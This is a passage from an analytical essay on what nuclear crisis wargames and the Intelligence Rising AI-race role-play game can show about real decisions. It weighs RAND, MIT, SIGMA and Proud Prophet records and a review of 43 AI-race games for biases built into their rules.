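Emery argues that if self-interest or deterrence alone had guided the players, neither game should have gone nuclear. Only the social scientists' players held back, and he attributes the difference to their emotions. He suggests that their game was realistic enough to make them feel responsible for their actions, and that this engaged their moral intuitions, although the surviving records of both games contain no explicit moral arguments. Players in the mathematicians' game, by contrast, could treat an attack as subtracting percentages. Emery draws on Aristotle's view that good choices depend on judging particular circumstances, and on David Hume's view that moral concern grows out of sympathy.

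His best evidence comes from people who saw the social scientists' game. W.P. Davison, a RAND researcher, wrote in 1958 that participants "acquired a sense of crushing responsibility", and that people who had called for bold policies in the classroom or in print became as cautious as the governments they had criticised. Goldhamer and Speier reported that players gained insight into the pressure and moral difficulty of making foreign policy, though they partly credited the participants' earnestness. Davison's observation is valuable because it compares the same people inside and outside the game. But these witnesses had designed the game or, in Davison's case, directed a similar one at MIT, and they reported impressions rather than measurements.

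The argument against self-interest as an explanation is weaker. Under the mathematicians' damage table, a player who cared only about winning could have had a good reason to strike first. Self-interest could therefore lead to war in one game and restraint in the other, because the rules gave the same act different consequences. This explanation also has gaps. The table comes from a 1955 document, but the round that opened with hydrogen bombs had taken place by May 1954, possibly under different rules. The bombings also didn't help either superpower in that round, since the Middle East ended up occupying both. Emery concedes that self-interest explains the restraint in the social scientists' game at least as plausibly as ethics does.

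The social scientists' rules may also have made restraint likely before anyone played. The Soviet and European teams had to behave as their governments probably would, and no government had used a nuclear weapon since 1945. If the Soviet players thought Moscow would not start a nuclear war, they could not start one either. The referees could also have rejected a sudden attack as inconsistent with a country's past decisions, although Emery doesn't report that they ever had to. Only the American team was free to choose its own strategy, and in the fourth round it had three members.

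The Soviet team avoided aggressive moves in the fourth round, so the game may never have reached a point at which a government would seriously consider a nuclear attack. Bloomfield warned that a game about a flashpoint such as Berlin could end within five minutes if one side had no real alternative to committing its strategic forces. Players' restraint in a round without such a crisis is weak evidence of how they would behave in one.

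The two games differed in almost every other way too. The mathematicians' players could see their rivals' boards, while the social scientists' players depended on referees who might mislead them. The mathematicians' group included one political scientist, while the social scientists' group was mostly regional experts, joined in the last round by diplomats. To isolate the effect of realism, RAND would have had to change one feature at a time or have the same people play both games. Researchers have since run such experiments on wargames.

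Four rounds are also very few, especially as two of them were short trials. The rounds were not independent, since six of the eight participants in the first also took part in the fourth. Even if each of the two full rounds had had a 50 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, there would have been a 25 percent chance that neither did.

Better evidence about the mathematicians' players may still exist. RAND recorded their entire two-week game but had no machine that could play the recordings when Emery did his research. He acknowledges that it is "not certain why" these players used nuclear weapons so readily, and suggests that they may not have taken the game seriously or may have been deliberately testing its limits. He has testimony about how the other group felt, but he has to infer how the mathematicians' players felt from what they did. If the main sign of their detachment is that they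 launched nuclear attacks, detachment is a poor explanation for the attacks.

Working with abstract numbers doesn't always make people detached, either. Jim Lipp, also on RAND's staff, wasn't playing a role when he calculated that using a hydrogen bomb in Europe would kill nearly two million people even in the best circumstances. The idea nearly made him vomit, and he asked to leave the project.

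### What the formal scheme left out

People made the decisions in both games. The mathematicians did not solve their game for an equilibrium, and the American player's decision to open with hydrogen bombs was not derived from theory. The comparison therefore can't show whether game theory would have predicted war, or whether free play is a better guide to an AI race than a model such as *Racing to the Precipice*. It is better evidence of the kinds of behaviour each set of rules allowed.

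The trouble with France is one example. The mathematicians' game included alliances, but its players jointly managed nineteen countries, so no one was assigned to play a difficult ally. In the social scientists' game, French players represented their own government, and the Americans had to deal with their changes of mind. The Soviet team's peaceful policy is another example. It worked because European players doubted whether the alliance's war plans were worth paying for, and no peg or chip is known to have represented such a doubt. A modeller could add both effects to a formal scheme, but only after realising that they mattered.

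Shubik and Brewer (1971), in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming*, noted the same limit in games with rigid rules, but also reported the complaint that free-form games are unscientific because nobody can replicate them. The social scientists' game had this weakness, because a different team playing France might have been a loyal ally, and four rounds give little evidence of how likely that was.

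A game with rigid rules can still produce surprising results. In the round that opened with hydrogen bombs, the player who stayed out of the exchange gained the most. Two-player race models cannot represent this outcome because they have no third party to benefit when the rivals ruin each other.

Both games also left out accidents, the kind of disaster at the centre of most race models. According to Emery, neither group of designers considered accidental nuclear launches, and the social scientists did not include launches caused by misperception either. Their game was therefore realistic about diplomacy but much less so about how a nuclear war might begin. Its players could show caution about ordering an attack, but they could not show how much money or military readiness they would have given up to make an accident less likely. That second decision is closer to choosing a safety level in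 a race model.

The players may also have behaved differently from the governments they represented. Goldsen thought that Soviet leaders were more patient than Americans and more willing to sacrifice human values for their aims, which Emery says may have been projection. Bloomfield doubted that "culture-bound Americans" would react as people from very different societies would. Page and his two RAND teammates could offer an informed American opinion of how Moscow might treat NATO, but no Soviet official was there to correct it. The analysis of nuclear sharing depended less on these impersonations, because American and European officials could judge for themselves whether its conditions were acceptable.

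## Crisis games after RAND and the dispute over their worth

The four rounds of RAND's role-playing game were too few to show whether players are usually cautious about nuclear weapons. Many more games followed. MIT ran its first in 1958, and *Beyond the Black Box* (Mobley, 1987) dates the political-military games of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, to 1962. People often call these exercises crisis games because each opens with an emergency that demands a decision.

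### Nuclear restraint in 26 games

*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) examines the records of 26 American political-military games played from 1958 to 1972 against opponents with and without nuclear weapons. The players included senior political and military leaders, who explained their decisions in long discussions after play. Historians rarely get such explanations from a real crisis.

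Players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and Pauly searched the records for five kinds of reason for this. Ludvik's (2019) assessment of Pauly's work, *Article Review 120*, gives the counts.

| Reason | What it means | Games |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterrence** | The enemy might retaliate | 12 |
| **Practicality** | Nuclear weapons were unnecessary or less effective than conventional ones | 9 |
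| **Reputation** | Using them would damage the country's standing | 8 |
| **Ethics** | Using them would be wrong | 3 |
| **Precedent** | Using them would break the tradition of non-use since 1945 | 1 |

One game could count under several reasons, and even deterrence came up in fewer than half of the games. Ludvik later says ethics came up in two.

Players don't necessarily hold back from using nuclear weapons for the reasons they discuss. Deterrence was the only reason raised in five games, and practicality was the only reason raised in one. The other three reasons always came up alongside others, so Ludvik argues that the records aren't enough to tell whether any of the three would have sufficed alone. He also considers about a quarter of the coding decisions debatable. In EPSILON, a 1972 game, for example, players worried about escalation but also saw no real role for nuclear weapons in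 a limited conflict. Pauly coded this as deterrence, though practicality fits too.

The 26 games also mix crises in which a government might have considered nuclear weapons with crises in which it probably wouldn't have. Ludvik picked out MIT's first game, about Poland, because Pauly's short description doesn't establish whether restraint there was surprising. Earlier sources suggest that it wasn't, because the American team's limited aims gave it little reason to use a nuclear weapon. Bloomfield, who ran the game, described the crisis as a coup against Poland's regime. Barringer and Whaley recorded in *A Survey Study of the M.I.T. Political-Military Gaming Experience* (1965) that American policy in the game was not designed to draw Poland out of the Soviet bloc.

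A game in MIT's later DETEX series is much better evidence of restraint. Its designers tried to make small nuclear weapons attractive and to minimise the risk of using them, but the American players never saw how nuclear bombing could deter further attacks.

Other organisers had the same trouble. A participant in games of the early 1960s told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that the control team, which refereed, fed both sides false information to provoke aggressive moves, but this rarely worked. The organisers of one game had planned to study the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's nuclear bombers, because they expected any war to turn nuclear quickly. After many games, almost nothing had happened there. The participant thought that senior American officials couldn't bring themselves to be reckless even in play, and that they expected Soviet leaders to be equally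 careful. This account is useful evidence of how officials in Washington thought, but it reveals little about Soviet leaders because Americans and their allies played the Soviet side.

Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s were much less cautious than the officials. Ludvik concludes that surveys of the public are a poor guide to how leaders would decide. The comparison can't show what caused the difference, though, because the students differed from the officials in age, knowledge and responsibility all at once.

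Ludvik also reads the near-absence of moral argument as evidence against a nuclear taboo, a shared moral rule against using nuclear weapons. But people seldom argue about an option that nobody seriously proposes. In *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, Emery considered a similar lack of moral argument at RAND compatible with moral restraint. Counting moral arguments can't settle whether Ludvik or Emery is right.

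### What MIT's players said they learned

Barringer and Whaley tried to survey all 148 people who had played in MIT's nine games, and 82 responded, either in interviews or by postal questionnaire. The respondents closely resembled the whole group in occupation, role played and five other characteristics, but they may still have liked gaming more than those who didn't reply. MIT was also assessing its own work, a risk that Bloomfield acknowledged in the preface.

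Almost 70 percent of respondents said they had learned something. About 40 percent named a lesson about how governments plan foreign policy, and 38 percent named one about handling crises. Barringer and Whaley concluded that the games mostly sharpened players' awareness of things they already knew. The ratings fit this conclusion, since most professional groups valued games highest for their own line of work. Academics preferred them for teaching, State Department staff for planning, and Defense Department staff for training.

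Respondents also scored games for thirteen uses, on a scale from 0 to 6. Training diplomats and officers got 4.3, and discovering unexpected policy options got 4.2. Working out how other countries would react to American policy got 3.4, which tied for the lowest score. People with firsthand experience of the method therefore thought it better for finding new options than for prediction. When asked what had been unrealistic, about half of those who answered cited how the control team had guided the game.

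Some of their answers suggest less restraint. Of 79 respondents, 25 said they had acted more aggressively than they would have expected, and 10 said less aggressively. The figures for willingness to take risks were similar. Players can avoid nuclear war and still be bolder than usual, and Barringer and Whaley thought the absence of real penalties might have this effect.

### SIGMA and the war in Vietnam

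The SIGMA games are the best-known case of a warning from a crisis game. Senior officials, including national security adviser McGeorge Bundy and Air Force General Curtis LeMay, played them in the Pentagon between 1962 and 1967, while the United States was going to war in Vietnam. Each game took almost 1,000 hours of work to design and run.

*The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* (Schneider and Ganz, 2024) describes a consistent pattern in which the American team tried to bomb North Vietnam into submission, but the bombing failed and the war dragged on. The team hoped to destroy important targets and break the morale of the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South. In the 1962 game, the communist team explained that "our objective was to win even though it might take years", while the Americans seemed to want only to avoid losing. According to the report on the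 first SIGMA game of 1964, the government would need strong support from Congress and the public.

The United States began sustained bombing of North Vietnam in 1965 and sent large numbers of ground troops. Its forces left in 1973, and South Vietnam fell two years later. The games therefore anticipated much of what happened, including the long stalemate and the importance of American public opinion.

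The claim that the games proved bombing would fail needs qualifying, because the bombing was simulated and somebody had to decide what it achieved. In 1964, the game's director wrote that North Vietnam could probably absorb whatever South Vietnam could then inflict by air and commando raids. This was a referee's judgement about South Vietnam's limited means, not the full weight of American air power. Critics of the games, who included LeMay, Bundy and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, complained that the designers had given too little weight to air power. The objection served the Air Force's interests, but it was fair to question a result that was built into the game. In 1966, the American team and the control team were still arguing about when bombing could bring North Vietnam to negotiate.

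Schneider and Ganz emphasise that the findings were consistent across different players, scenarios and rules. This agreement is persuasive if different referees reached it independently, but less so if they shared a view of bombing or had learned from earlier games. By 1966, the control team could also see how the real war was going, so a pessimistic result that year is little evidence that the games could predict its course.

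The games influenced some players. CIA director John McCone and Undersecretary of State George Ball recorded that playing had lowered their confidence in bombing and escalation. In 1964, Ball asked Secretary of State Dean Rusk why the government was considering air attacks after "a recently played war game that demonstrated the ineffectiveness of such a tactic". State Department and National Security Council officials also used evidence from the games in their deliberations.

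But Schneider and Ganz have found no evidence that the results went beyond McNamara to President Lyndon Johnson. The documents therefore support the story that officials received a warning and went to war anyway, but not that Johnson himself read the warning and ignored it.

The first SIGMA game of 1964 is the game in Pauly's study in which practicality was the only reason for not using nuclear weapons. Such restraint depends on the military situation and might not hold in a scenario where nuclear weapons looked useful.

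### Proud Prophet

Quantitative analysis dominated much of American defence planning in the 1960s and 1970s, and Mobley says many analysts considered games slow and imprecise. Interest in games revived in the 1980s. In 1982, Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon's director of net assessment, criticised the standard calculations of nuclear exchanges and urged colleagues to explore gaming as a supplement to them.

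Proud Prophet, a secret Pentagon game about nuclear war, followed in 1983. In the popular story, limited nuclear strikes grew into a catastrophe, and the shock persuaded the Reagan administration to give up the idea of limited nuclear war. *Nuclear War Games* (2024), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, describes a 1983 nuclear game with details that fit the escalation part of that story. The two sides tried to spare the continental United States and European Russia, but casualties exceeded those of the Second World War while the fighting was still mostly "tactical". Neither side would consider surrender, and the players became genuinely angry.

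These players crossed a line that the officials in Pauly's games were reluctant to cross, so not every crisis game produces restraint. Their anger also matters because theories of nuclear strategy assume rational leaders. The blog post suggests that leaders in a real war might become just as angry, with much worse information about the damage. That is a reason to plan for anger, but one game can't show how often anger would lead to escalation.

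A vivid account of the fighting is not evidence that the game affected policy. Showing that would require something like Ball's letter, in which an official used a game to argue about a particular decision, and a way to separate the game's effect from the many other reasons for fearing nuclear war in 1983.

### Which games people remember

A crisis game that seems to have predicted later events makes a better story than one that doesn't. If officials play 50 games, and each has a one-in-ten chance of resembling later events, about five will look prophetic. If people retell only those five, the method will seem far more accurate than it is.

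Some of the forgotten cases come from MIT. Bloomfield's students became known for anticipating the rebellion in Algeria, but Barringer and Whaley's appendix records outcomes from other games at the same centre. In one, American and Soviet forces both intervened in a civil war in Iran. Neither country intervened when the Shah fell in the revolution of 1978 and 1979. In another game, the United States and China entered a major military confrontation in Vietnam. Both became involved there, but they never went to war with each other. Anyone looking for a game that foresaw the Vietnam War would choose SIGMA rather than this one.

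None of these outcomes was strictly a forecast. The Vietnam game assumed that North Vietnam would invade, the South would counterattack successfully and China would intervene, but events took a different course. If a game doesn't count as wrong when its starting conditions never occur, it also shouldn't count as right merely because something similar happens later.

Secrecy and poor record-keeping also make a fair count harder. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution has said that detailed records of what players did, and why, generally survive only when the control team included a stenographer. Pauly's study is less prone to selection bias than a collection of famous stories, because he gathered 26 games to answer a question about nuclear use, whether or not their scenarios came true. It still depends on which records somebody kept and the government released. Ludvik notes that officials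 classify the weapons data in these files rather than the players' deliberations, so censors are less likely to have removed embarrassing decisions.

RAND once made a more systematic comparison, though not with crisis games. In 1962 it played a planning game six times, with players building up American and Soviet forces over ten imaginary years. *A Retrospective Look at Some Strategy and Force Evaluation Games* (Brown and Paxson, 1975) compared the results with the forces that the two countries went on to build. Unforeseen changes in policy and technology explained much of the difference. The game involved no role-playing, and RAND used it for orientation rather than forecasting, so its errors don't count against SIGMA. But the same method would work for crisis games if organisers listed every game in advance and later reported all the results. Controlled experiments on forecasting go further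 by also comparing role-play with other methods.

### Levine, Schelling and Jones

In 1964, three RAND researchers argued over whether crisis games were worth playing. Robert Levine criticized the games, and Thomas Schelling and William Jones defended them. According to the blog post *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), they circulated their drafts in RAND's internal mail, and Levine republished them in 1991 as *Crisis games 27 years later* because he thought the issues were still relevant.

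The dispute was about a method that RAND was using at the time. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964) reported on three gaming experiments there and compared escalation in games with escalation in real crises. Jones was one of the main contributors to that series of experiments, and Levine also took part.

Levine feared that games can teach false lessons because they are vivid. Players live through only one of many possible scenarios, so a plausible story starts to feel like a probable one. He also objected to "ersatz history", meaning scenarios far removed from present events, and "ersatz people", meaning players who differ from the leaders they represent. He warned that readers will probably treat a game's result as a policy conclusion if the write-up makes it sound like one.

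Schelling began his defence by defining a game. It needs at least two groups making decisions, and neither can know everything the other is planning or has been told. This separation can produce misunderstandings, threats, bargaining and failed signals, which one person cannot generate alone. He compared the problem to drawing a picture with a face hidden in it. The artist can't judge how hard the face is to find, having already seen where it is. Similarly, a government that designs a signal can't easily judge whether its rival will understand it, so it helps to try the signal on someone who didn't help design it.

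Jones answered the complaint about artificial history by arguing that a designer could start from today's newspapers and add only tomorrow's equipment, since disputes such as the one between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus would probably last for years. He thought this was better than some of the methods planners used to decide what weapons to buy, such as preparing to refight the last war, though he didn't claim it was perfect. The MIT survey gives him some support. A fifth of the respondents who named something unrealistic complained about the scenario's assumptions, and Barringer and Whaley concluded that players did better when a scenario stayed close to the present.

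Schelling and Levine were partly talking about different things. Schelling described what happens between teams during play, while Levine worried about what people believe afterwards. A game can reveal a real misunderstanding and still leave its players too confident that the crisis would unfold the same way again.

Barringer and Whaley's survey contains a small test of Levine's fear that playing a scenario makes it seem probable. They described events from the MIT games and asked respondents what was most likely to happen. For one question from each of six situations, the table compares the answers of people who had played that game with those of all other respondents.

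| What happened in the game | Players who expected it | Others who expected it |
|---|---|---|
| **Poland:** US policy does not aim to draw the country out of the Soviet bloc | 3 of 5 | 34 of 61 |
| **Iran:** American and Soviet forces both intervene | 0 of 8 | 12 of 60 |
| **Burma:** the Soviet Union and China are temporarily reconciled | 6 of 14 | 16 of 54 |
| **Angola:** civil war sets off a chain reaction across Black Africa | 8 of 8 | 34 of 62 |
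| **Israel:** the US acts alone on its behalf while also going to the United Nations | 5 of 7 | 13 of 56 |
| **Vietnam:** the US and China enter a major military confrontation | 7 of 8 | 56 of 63 |

Barringer and Whaley found no significant difference across their fourteen questions and concluded that playing doesn't narrow a person's choices. The test can't support that conclusion, because very few players answered each question and the questions measured what players thought was likely, not how many options they could think of.

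The answers give only mixed support to Levine's claim about players' judgement. Those on Angola and Israel fit the claim. Barringer and Whaley put the probability that chance explained these gaps at 15 and 40 percent, but an exact test on their counts gives about 2 percent for each. With fourteen questions, one such gap could easily be luck, though two are harder to attribute to it. The players' expertise could also explain the gaps, because MIT invited many of them for their knowledge of a region. The answers on Iran count against the claim, since none of the eight players expected the double intervention that had occurred in their game.

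His warning about how people use results is more convincing. Ball wrote that a game had "demonstrated" that bombing was ineffective, although the control team had decided what the bombing achieved. Ball was right about the war, but if the referees had believed in air power, a general could have cited a game just as confidently for the opposite policy.

The best support for Schelling's claim comes from a game that hardly anyone retells. The participant who spoke to WGBH described an exercise in which American, British, French and German players tested a new agreement for handling crises. The agreement divided a crisis into three stages and fixed in advance what the allies would do in each, which was meant to spare them an argument during an emergency. After two and a half days of play, everyone agreed that its main effect had been to shift the debate from what to do next to which stage they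 had reached, with the same arguments as before.

The players came from the governments that would have had to use the agreement, so that finding doesn't depend on a referee's guess about bomb damage or on Americans imitating Soviet leaders. The flaw appeared only when several governments with different interests tried to apply the same words. A careful analyst might have spotted it on paper, but nobody tested whether one would have.

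## Intelligence Rising: 43 games of an AI race

In Intelligence Rising, players act out a race between the United States, China and their leading AI companies. The most advanced AI in the game is called radically transformative AI, and its effects are on the scale of the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed 43 games and reported that no team delayed deploying it because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitators, who referee the game, offered that choice in almost every game. Many of the players worked on AI or worried about its dangers, so one might have expected a few to wait.

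A game's rules can reward recklessness. RAND's mathematicians wrote rules that gave an advantage to whoever struck first, and their players started nuclear wars. We need to know what Intelligence Rising rewarded before we draw conclusions from it about real companies and governments.

### How a turn works

Shahar Avin came up with the idea for the game. According to *Intelligence Rising*, a page by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, he took part in a three-person role-play about AI in 2017 that "did not end well". The first versions of his game were free play. He and his colleagues added fixed rules for research in 2019 and moved the game online in 2020. They made no significant changes to the online version's core rules during the period the review covers.

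*A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides for new players, gives the basic rules. The four teams are the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent, though other games have used other companies. Each team has scores for hard power (military strength), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. It also has a stock of research "talent", as in the 2019 game. A round takes about half an hour and covers two years.

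1. The teams negotiate and make whatever deals they like.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions, such as proposing a law, hacking a rival or launching an attack. At least one must be public, so a team can keep the other secret.
3. Each team assigns all its talent, either to basic research or to turning earlier research into products and capabilities.
4. The facilitator rolls six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 counts as a success. One die therefore succeeds a third of the time. If a single success is enough, three dice succeed 70 percent of the time.
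5. The facilitator describes what happened, including any harm from new AI products and any change in global stability.

Research follows a technology tree, a chart showing which discoveries lead to others. In the online version, one branch covers language and models of the world, and the other covers reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. Early discoveries bring a team small rewards, such as 1 point of talent for a general language model, 1 of budget for a text-completion product, and 1 of soft power for an automated propaganda tool.

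The fourth and highest level leads to two kinds of radically transformative AI. One is AGI, which in this game means a single agent that pursues goals. The other is Comprehensive AI Services, a large set of specialised systems that together can do as much. A team that builds either still has to find out whether it is safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators decided this in different ways. In one game, Gruetzemacher rolled a ten-sided die, and at least one player expected earlier safety research to improve the odds.

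A team wins if it safely develops radically transformative AI, or if one of its four scores stays 3 points above the next highest for a full round. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if somebody builds radically transformative AI without enough safety. The slides don't include a way for the teams to win together.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this structure is implicitly zero-sum, meaning one team's gain is another's loss. It isn't strictly zero-sum, because everyone can lose at once. But a team that doesn't win gets nothing for surviving, so a player who cares only about winning has an enmity of 1, the highest value in *Racing to the Precipice*.

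As a made-up example, suppose a team can deploy now with a 60 percent chance of safety, or spend another round on safety research to raise the chance to 90 percent. If it waits, a rival has a 50 percent chance of deploying first, also with a 60 percent chance of safety. A team that cares only about winning deploys now, because its chance of winning safely is 60 percent if it deploys and 45 percent if it waits. A team that would be just as happy with a rival's safe victory waits, because waiting raises the chance that someone deploys a safe AI from 60 to 75 percent. With these numbers, waiting is better whenever enmity is below 0.5.

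### How one agreement broke down

Gruetzemacher and the players of one online game published their recollections of it. China, Tencent and Alphabet each had one player, and the United States had two.

Over six years of game time, the American players negotiated an agreement among all four teams to stop most research into new AI capabilities and work on safety instead. The United States would police Alphabet, and China would police Tencent. The agreement had no independent arbiter and didn't bind the companies that Gruetzemacher controlled, which kept advancing.

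Meanwhile, China had been secretly building up its cyber power since the first round. When China came close to winning on points, the American players agreed to ignore Alphabet's research into autonomous cyber weapons, which the agreement prohibited. Alphabet's player went further and researched human-level decision-making, one step short of AGI. The player reasoned that if anyone was going to build AGI, it should be Alphabet, which had the most talent and had done the most safety research. The player would have preferred to do the research in secret but didn't understand how secret moves worked.

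China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers. Alphabet had only one unit of talent left, and its attempt to build AGI failed. The United States retaliated with nuclear weapons but could not stop China, which eventually deployed safe Comprehensive AI Services and used them to establish communist rule over the world.

The rules and the facilitator strongly influenced this ending. The American players undermined their own agreement because China was about to win on points. A real government might well fear a rival's cyber power, but it wouldn't be eliminated for trailing by three points. One of the American players later realised that another team winning would have been better than everyone losing, and wished for a version of the game that all the teams could win together.

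China's player had planned only anonymous cyberattacks. The player recalled Gruetzemacher saying in private that other countries would condone military force. If that recollection is accurate, the facilitator removed an important reason not to attack.

Other events depended more on the players. China's player omitted a promise not to hack from a revised draft of the agreement, and the American negotiator signed it in a hurry without noticing. No rule called for this, and Schelling valued games for events of this kind.

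### Who played and what the facilitators recorded

The 43 games took place between September 2020 and July 2024 and involved almost 200 hours of play. After each game, the facilitator was supposed to fill in a form describing the main events and rating eleven themes, such as espionage, military threats and agreements between states, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues had forms for only 17 games. Facilitators also wrote reports for clients after about a quarter of the games. For games with neither a form nor a report, the findings depend on memory, in some cases of sessions up to four years earlier.

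Avin facilitated 20 of the games, James Fox 19 and Gruetzemacher 15, and some games had more than one facilitator. The review's fourth author, Alexander Saeri, facilitated none and gave each of the other three the forms from their own games. Each then listed answers to three questions, including one about recurring storylines, strategies and behaviour. The three grouped their answers and discussed them.

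This was a sensible way to collect impressions, and writing the lists separately limited how much the facilitators could influence each other at that stage. But nobody counted how often anything happened, so when the review describes something as happening "often" or "generally", it means three people agreed that it did.

The three facilitators, who also designed the game, have doctorates in the history and philosophy of science, computer science, and management information systems. None lists a degree in international relations, yet they had to decide what followed from an attack or the nationalisation of a company. They acknowledge that judging such actions in real time was difficult.

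Existing groups arranged 38 of the games, including seven for university courses, seven for think tanks or other non-profit organisations, six for student groups and four for AI companies. The other five took place at conferences of effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Many in the movement are very concerned about AI. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the participants worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. New groups usually heard about the game by word of mouth.

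Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the players' expertise made the games more realistic. It probably did so for the technology. In earlier games, though, Avin and colleagues had noticed that many players had some idea of what an American president can do and cares about, but not of what the head of a technology company or AI laboratory does. Some of the review's most important claims are about how companies behave, and only four of its games were for AI companies.

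The players' concern about AI could have biased the results in either direction. Someone who fears an AI disaster has more reason to be careful, but has probably also read many predictions that companies will race recklessly, and may play a chief executive that way. In the published game, China's player asked for the role to outmanoeuvre the others, whom the player expected to be kind people who wanted a happy ending.

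The review also combines online and in-person games. The facilitators found that people were more engaged and creative in person, but thought the difference did not directly affect the stories that emerged.

### Which results the rules produced

The table sorts the review's main findings about behaviour into three groups. Some are built-in results, which were likely before anyone played. A finding is a plausible product of play if players had a real alternative and the rules did not clearly favour what they chose. It is undecidable if the rules and the players' own judgement could each explain the behaviour and the records don't show which did.

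| Finding | Relevant features of the game | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies race each other** | No shared victory; teams must use all their talent every round | Built-in result |
| **Governments fall behind** | Companies pull ahead of passive governments by design | Built-in result |
| **Cooperation comes mostly from above** | Only governments can make laws, and companies race unless governments act | Mostly a built-in result |
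| **Companies promise safety but neglect it** | Unsafe AI makes everyone lose, including the company | Plausible product of play |
| **Teams secretly break agreements** | Each team can hide an action, but need not | Plausible product of play |
| **Companies and governments form national blocs** | Each superpower has one company on the board | Undecidable |
| **Teams steal AI secrets** | Every team has cyber power to use | Undecidable |
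| **The side that is behind attacks the leader** | A rival's victory ends the game | Undecidable |
| **Nobody delays deployment** | Deploying can win at once, and the session has a time limit | Undecidable |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that they designed the game so that "unless governments take proactive action on regulation or foresight, companies will race ahead". They report that companies outpaced governments in most games, and that governments generally reacted to problems with policies that soon lost relevance.

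Players could have avoided this by acting early, so the result was likely rather than certain. But a government team had only two policy actions every two years to deal with the companies, the rival superpower and any harm from new products. Real governments have thousands of officials working on different problems at the same time. The designers deliberately limited actions to make attention scarce, which also made slow government more likely.

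A version of the game introduced in 2023 has a "policy tree" based on research into policies for governing advanced AI. The review leaves out games played with this version. Comparing them with games of the older version could help show whether governments still fall behind when they have a better set of measures to choose from.

The rules also affect how much research the teams do. In almost all of the early games with a technology tree, Avin and colleagues saw players put everything they could into ever more advanced technology, even when its value was unclear or earlier advances had proved dangerous. Under the later rules, a team has to assign all its talent every round, so it can't choose to do less research. It can still choose what to research, and teams in the published game put much of their talent into safety.

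The designers also set the pace of progress, and the players had no say in it. Avin and colleagues acknowledged that they had sped up the technology so that dramatic changes would arrive while today's political world was still recognisable. They did this partly for drama and partly because role-play is good for exploring large and uncertain changes. With slower technology, governments would have had more rounds to negotiate a treaty or correct a bad policy. The assumption of fast progress may prove realistic. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* reported in 2025 that the game's makers were struggling to keep up with the real technology.

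Companies in the game often emphasised safety to governments but gave it low priority internally, even though an unsafe AI would make everyone lose, including them. Competition gave them a reason to hurry, but players had to decide for themselves how much safety to give up and whether to be honest about it. This isn't enough to show that real executives would mislead governments. It does give governments a reason to inspect companies' safety work rather than rely on what companies say about it.

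The way the game is played may also produce secret breaches of agreements. The rules let teams act in secret, and the facilitator decides who finds out. If a facilitator rarely exposed cheating, players would learn to cheat, so the games can't show how common cheating would be in reality. But a team could always keep its word. The games allow for secret breaches, which the five race models compared earlier leave out.

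National blocs are harder to judge, because the rules made them convenient but not inevitable. Alphabet and Tencent each had one obvious government to side with, and the basic set of teams had no European government or company to complicate that choice. But in early games with the same four organisations, Avin and colleagues saw several other kinds of alliance hold, including between governments and between the heads of rival laboratories.

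The players' slides include hacking other teams as a suggested use of cyber power, so thefts by hacking in the game are weak evidence of how often real companies or states would do the same. The game is more useful for exploring what happens after a theft, such as whether the victim retaliates or starts hiding its research.

Runner-up attacks, in which the side that is behind uses force to stop the leader from deploying decisive AI, are the most alarming of the recurring events. Governments made them in some games, and Axios reported that the game's developers had become more concerned about them over time. A player who expects to lose next round can attack with little to lose, provided that global stability stays above zero. A real government has more at stake because it has a population to protect. But if it believed that a rival's decisive AI would permanently end its independence, the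 game's rule would represent the stakes quite well, and a modeller could add such an attack to a race model to work out when it would benefit the attacker. We can't learn from the games whether real leaders would believe this.

Gruetzemacher also told Axios that race conditions were very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. In the published game, a new president won election largely because of public anger over Alphabet's breach, and later ordered the nuclear strikes. The facilitator narrates such events, so the games don't show how Americans would vote. But elections did come up in play, and all five race models in the earlier comparison omit them.

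### Why nobody waited

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also say that pauses earlier in the game often improved the outcome. This is compatible with the finding that nobody delayed deployment. Teams that pause early stop research while radically transformative AI is still some way off, and they can resume if a rival cheats. A team that delays deployment holds back a finished system that could win the game at once, while a rival may be only a round behind.

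In the earlier example, even a team that cares only about winning should wait if the chance of a rival deploying first is below one third. That chance is zero early in the game, when nobody can deploy yet. This fits Avin and colleagues' finding that safety agreements were easier to reach if cooperation began early, or if the players recognised a common threat.

The game's rules may partly build in the benefit of an early pause. If safety research improves the odds on the final roll, any pause that leaves time for it will improve them too. The game's designers had to guess how much real researchers could improve safety in a pause of the same length.

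Time pressure may also have discouraged teams from delaying deployment at the end of a game. A game has four to six rounds and usually lasts four or five hours, so a team that waits may run out of time to deploy. After an afternoon of play, most people also want to see how the story ends. If waiting takes a full round, it delays deployment by two years in the game, whereas a real company could postpone a release by three months and still release it afterwards.

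If all 43 games were independent and offered the choice to wait, we could be 95 percent confident from the absence of delays that teams in games like these wait less than about 7 percent of the time. With only the 17 games that have forms, the figure would be about 16 percent. The games weren't fully independent, because the same three people ran them, but it seems safe to say that these players, under these rules, very rarely waited.

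The published game, which was probably one of the 43, is nearly an exception. After defeating the United States, China spent years checking that its AI was safe before fully deploying it. This doesn't contradict the review if "imminent safety concerns" means a particular warning about a system that is ready to deploy. But China took its time once it had no serious rival left, which suggests that fear of losing, rather than indifference to safety, kept other teams from waiting. The designers could test this explanation by running games with a shared victory and no fixed end to see whether teams hold back more often.

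### What the designers claim for the game

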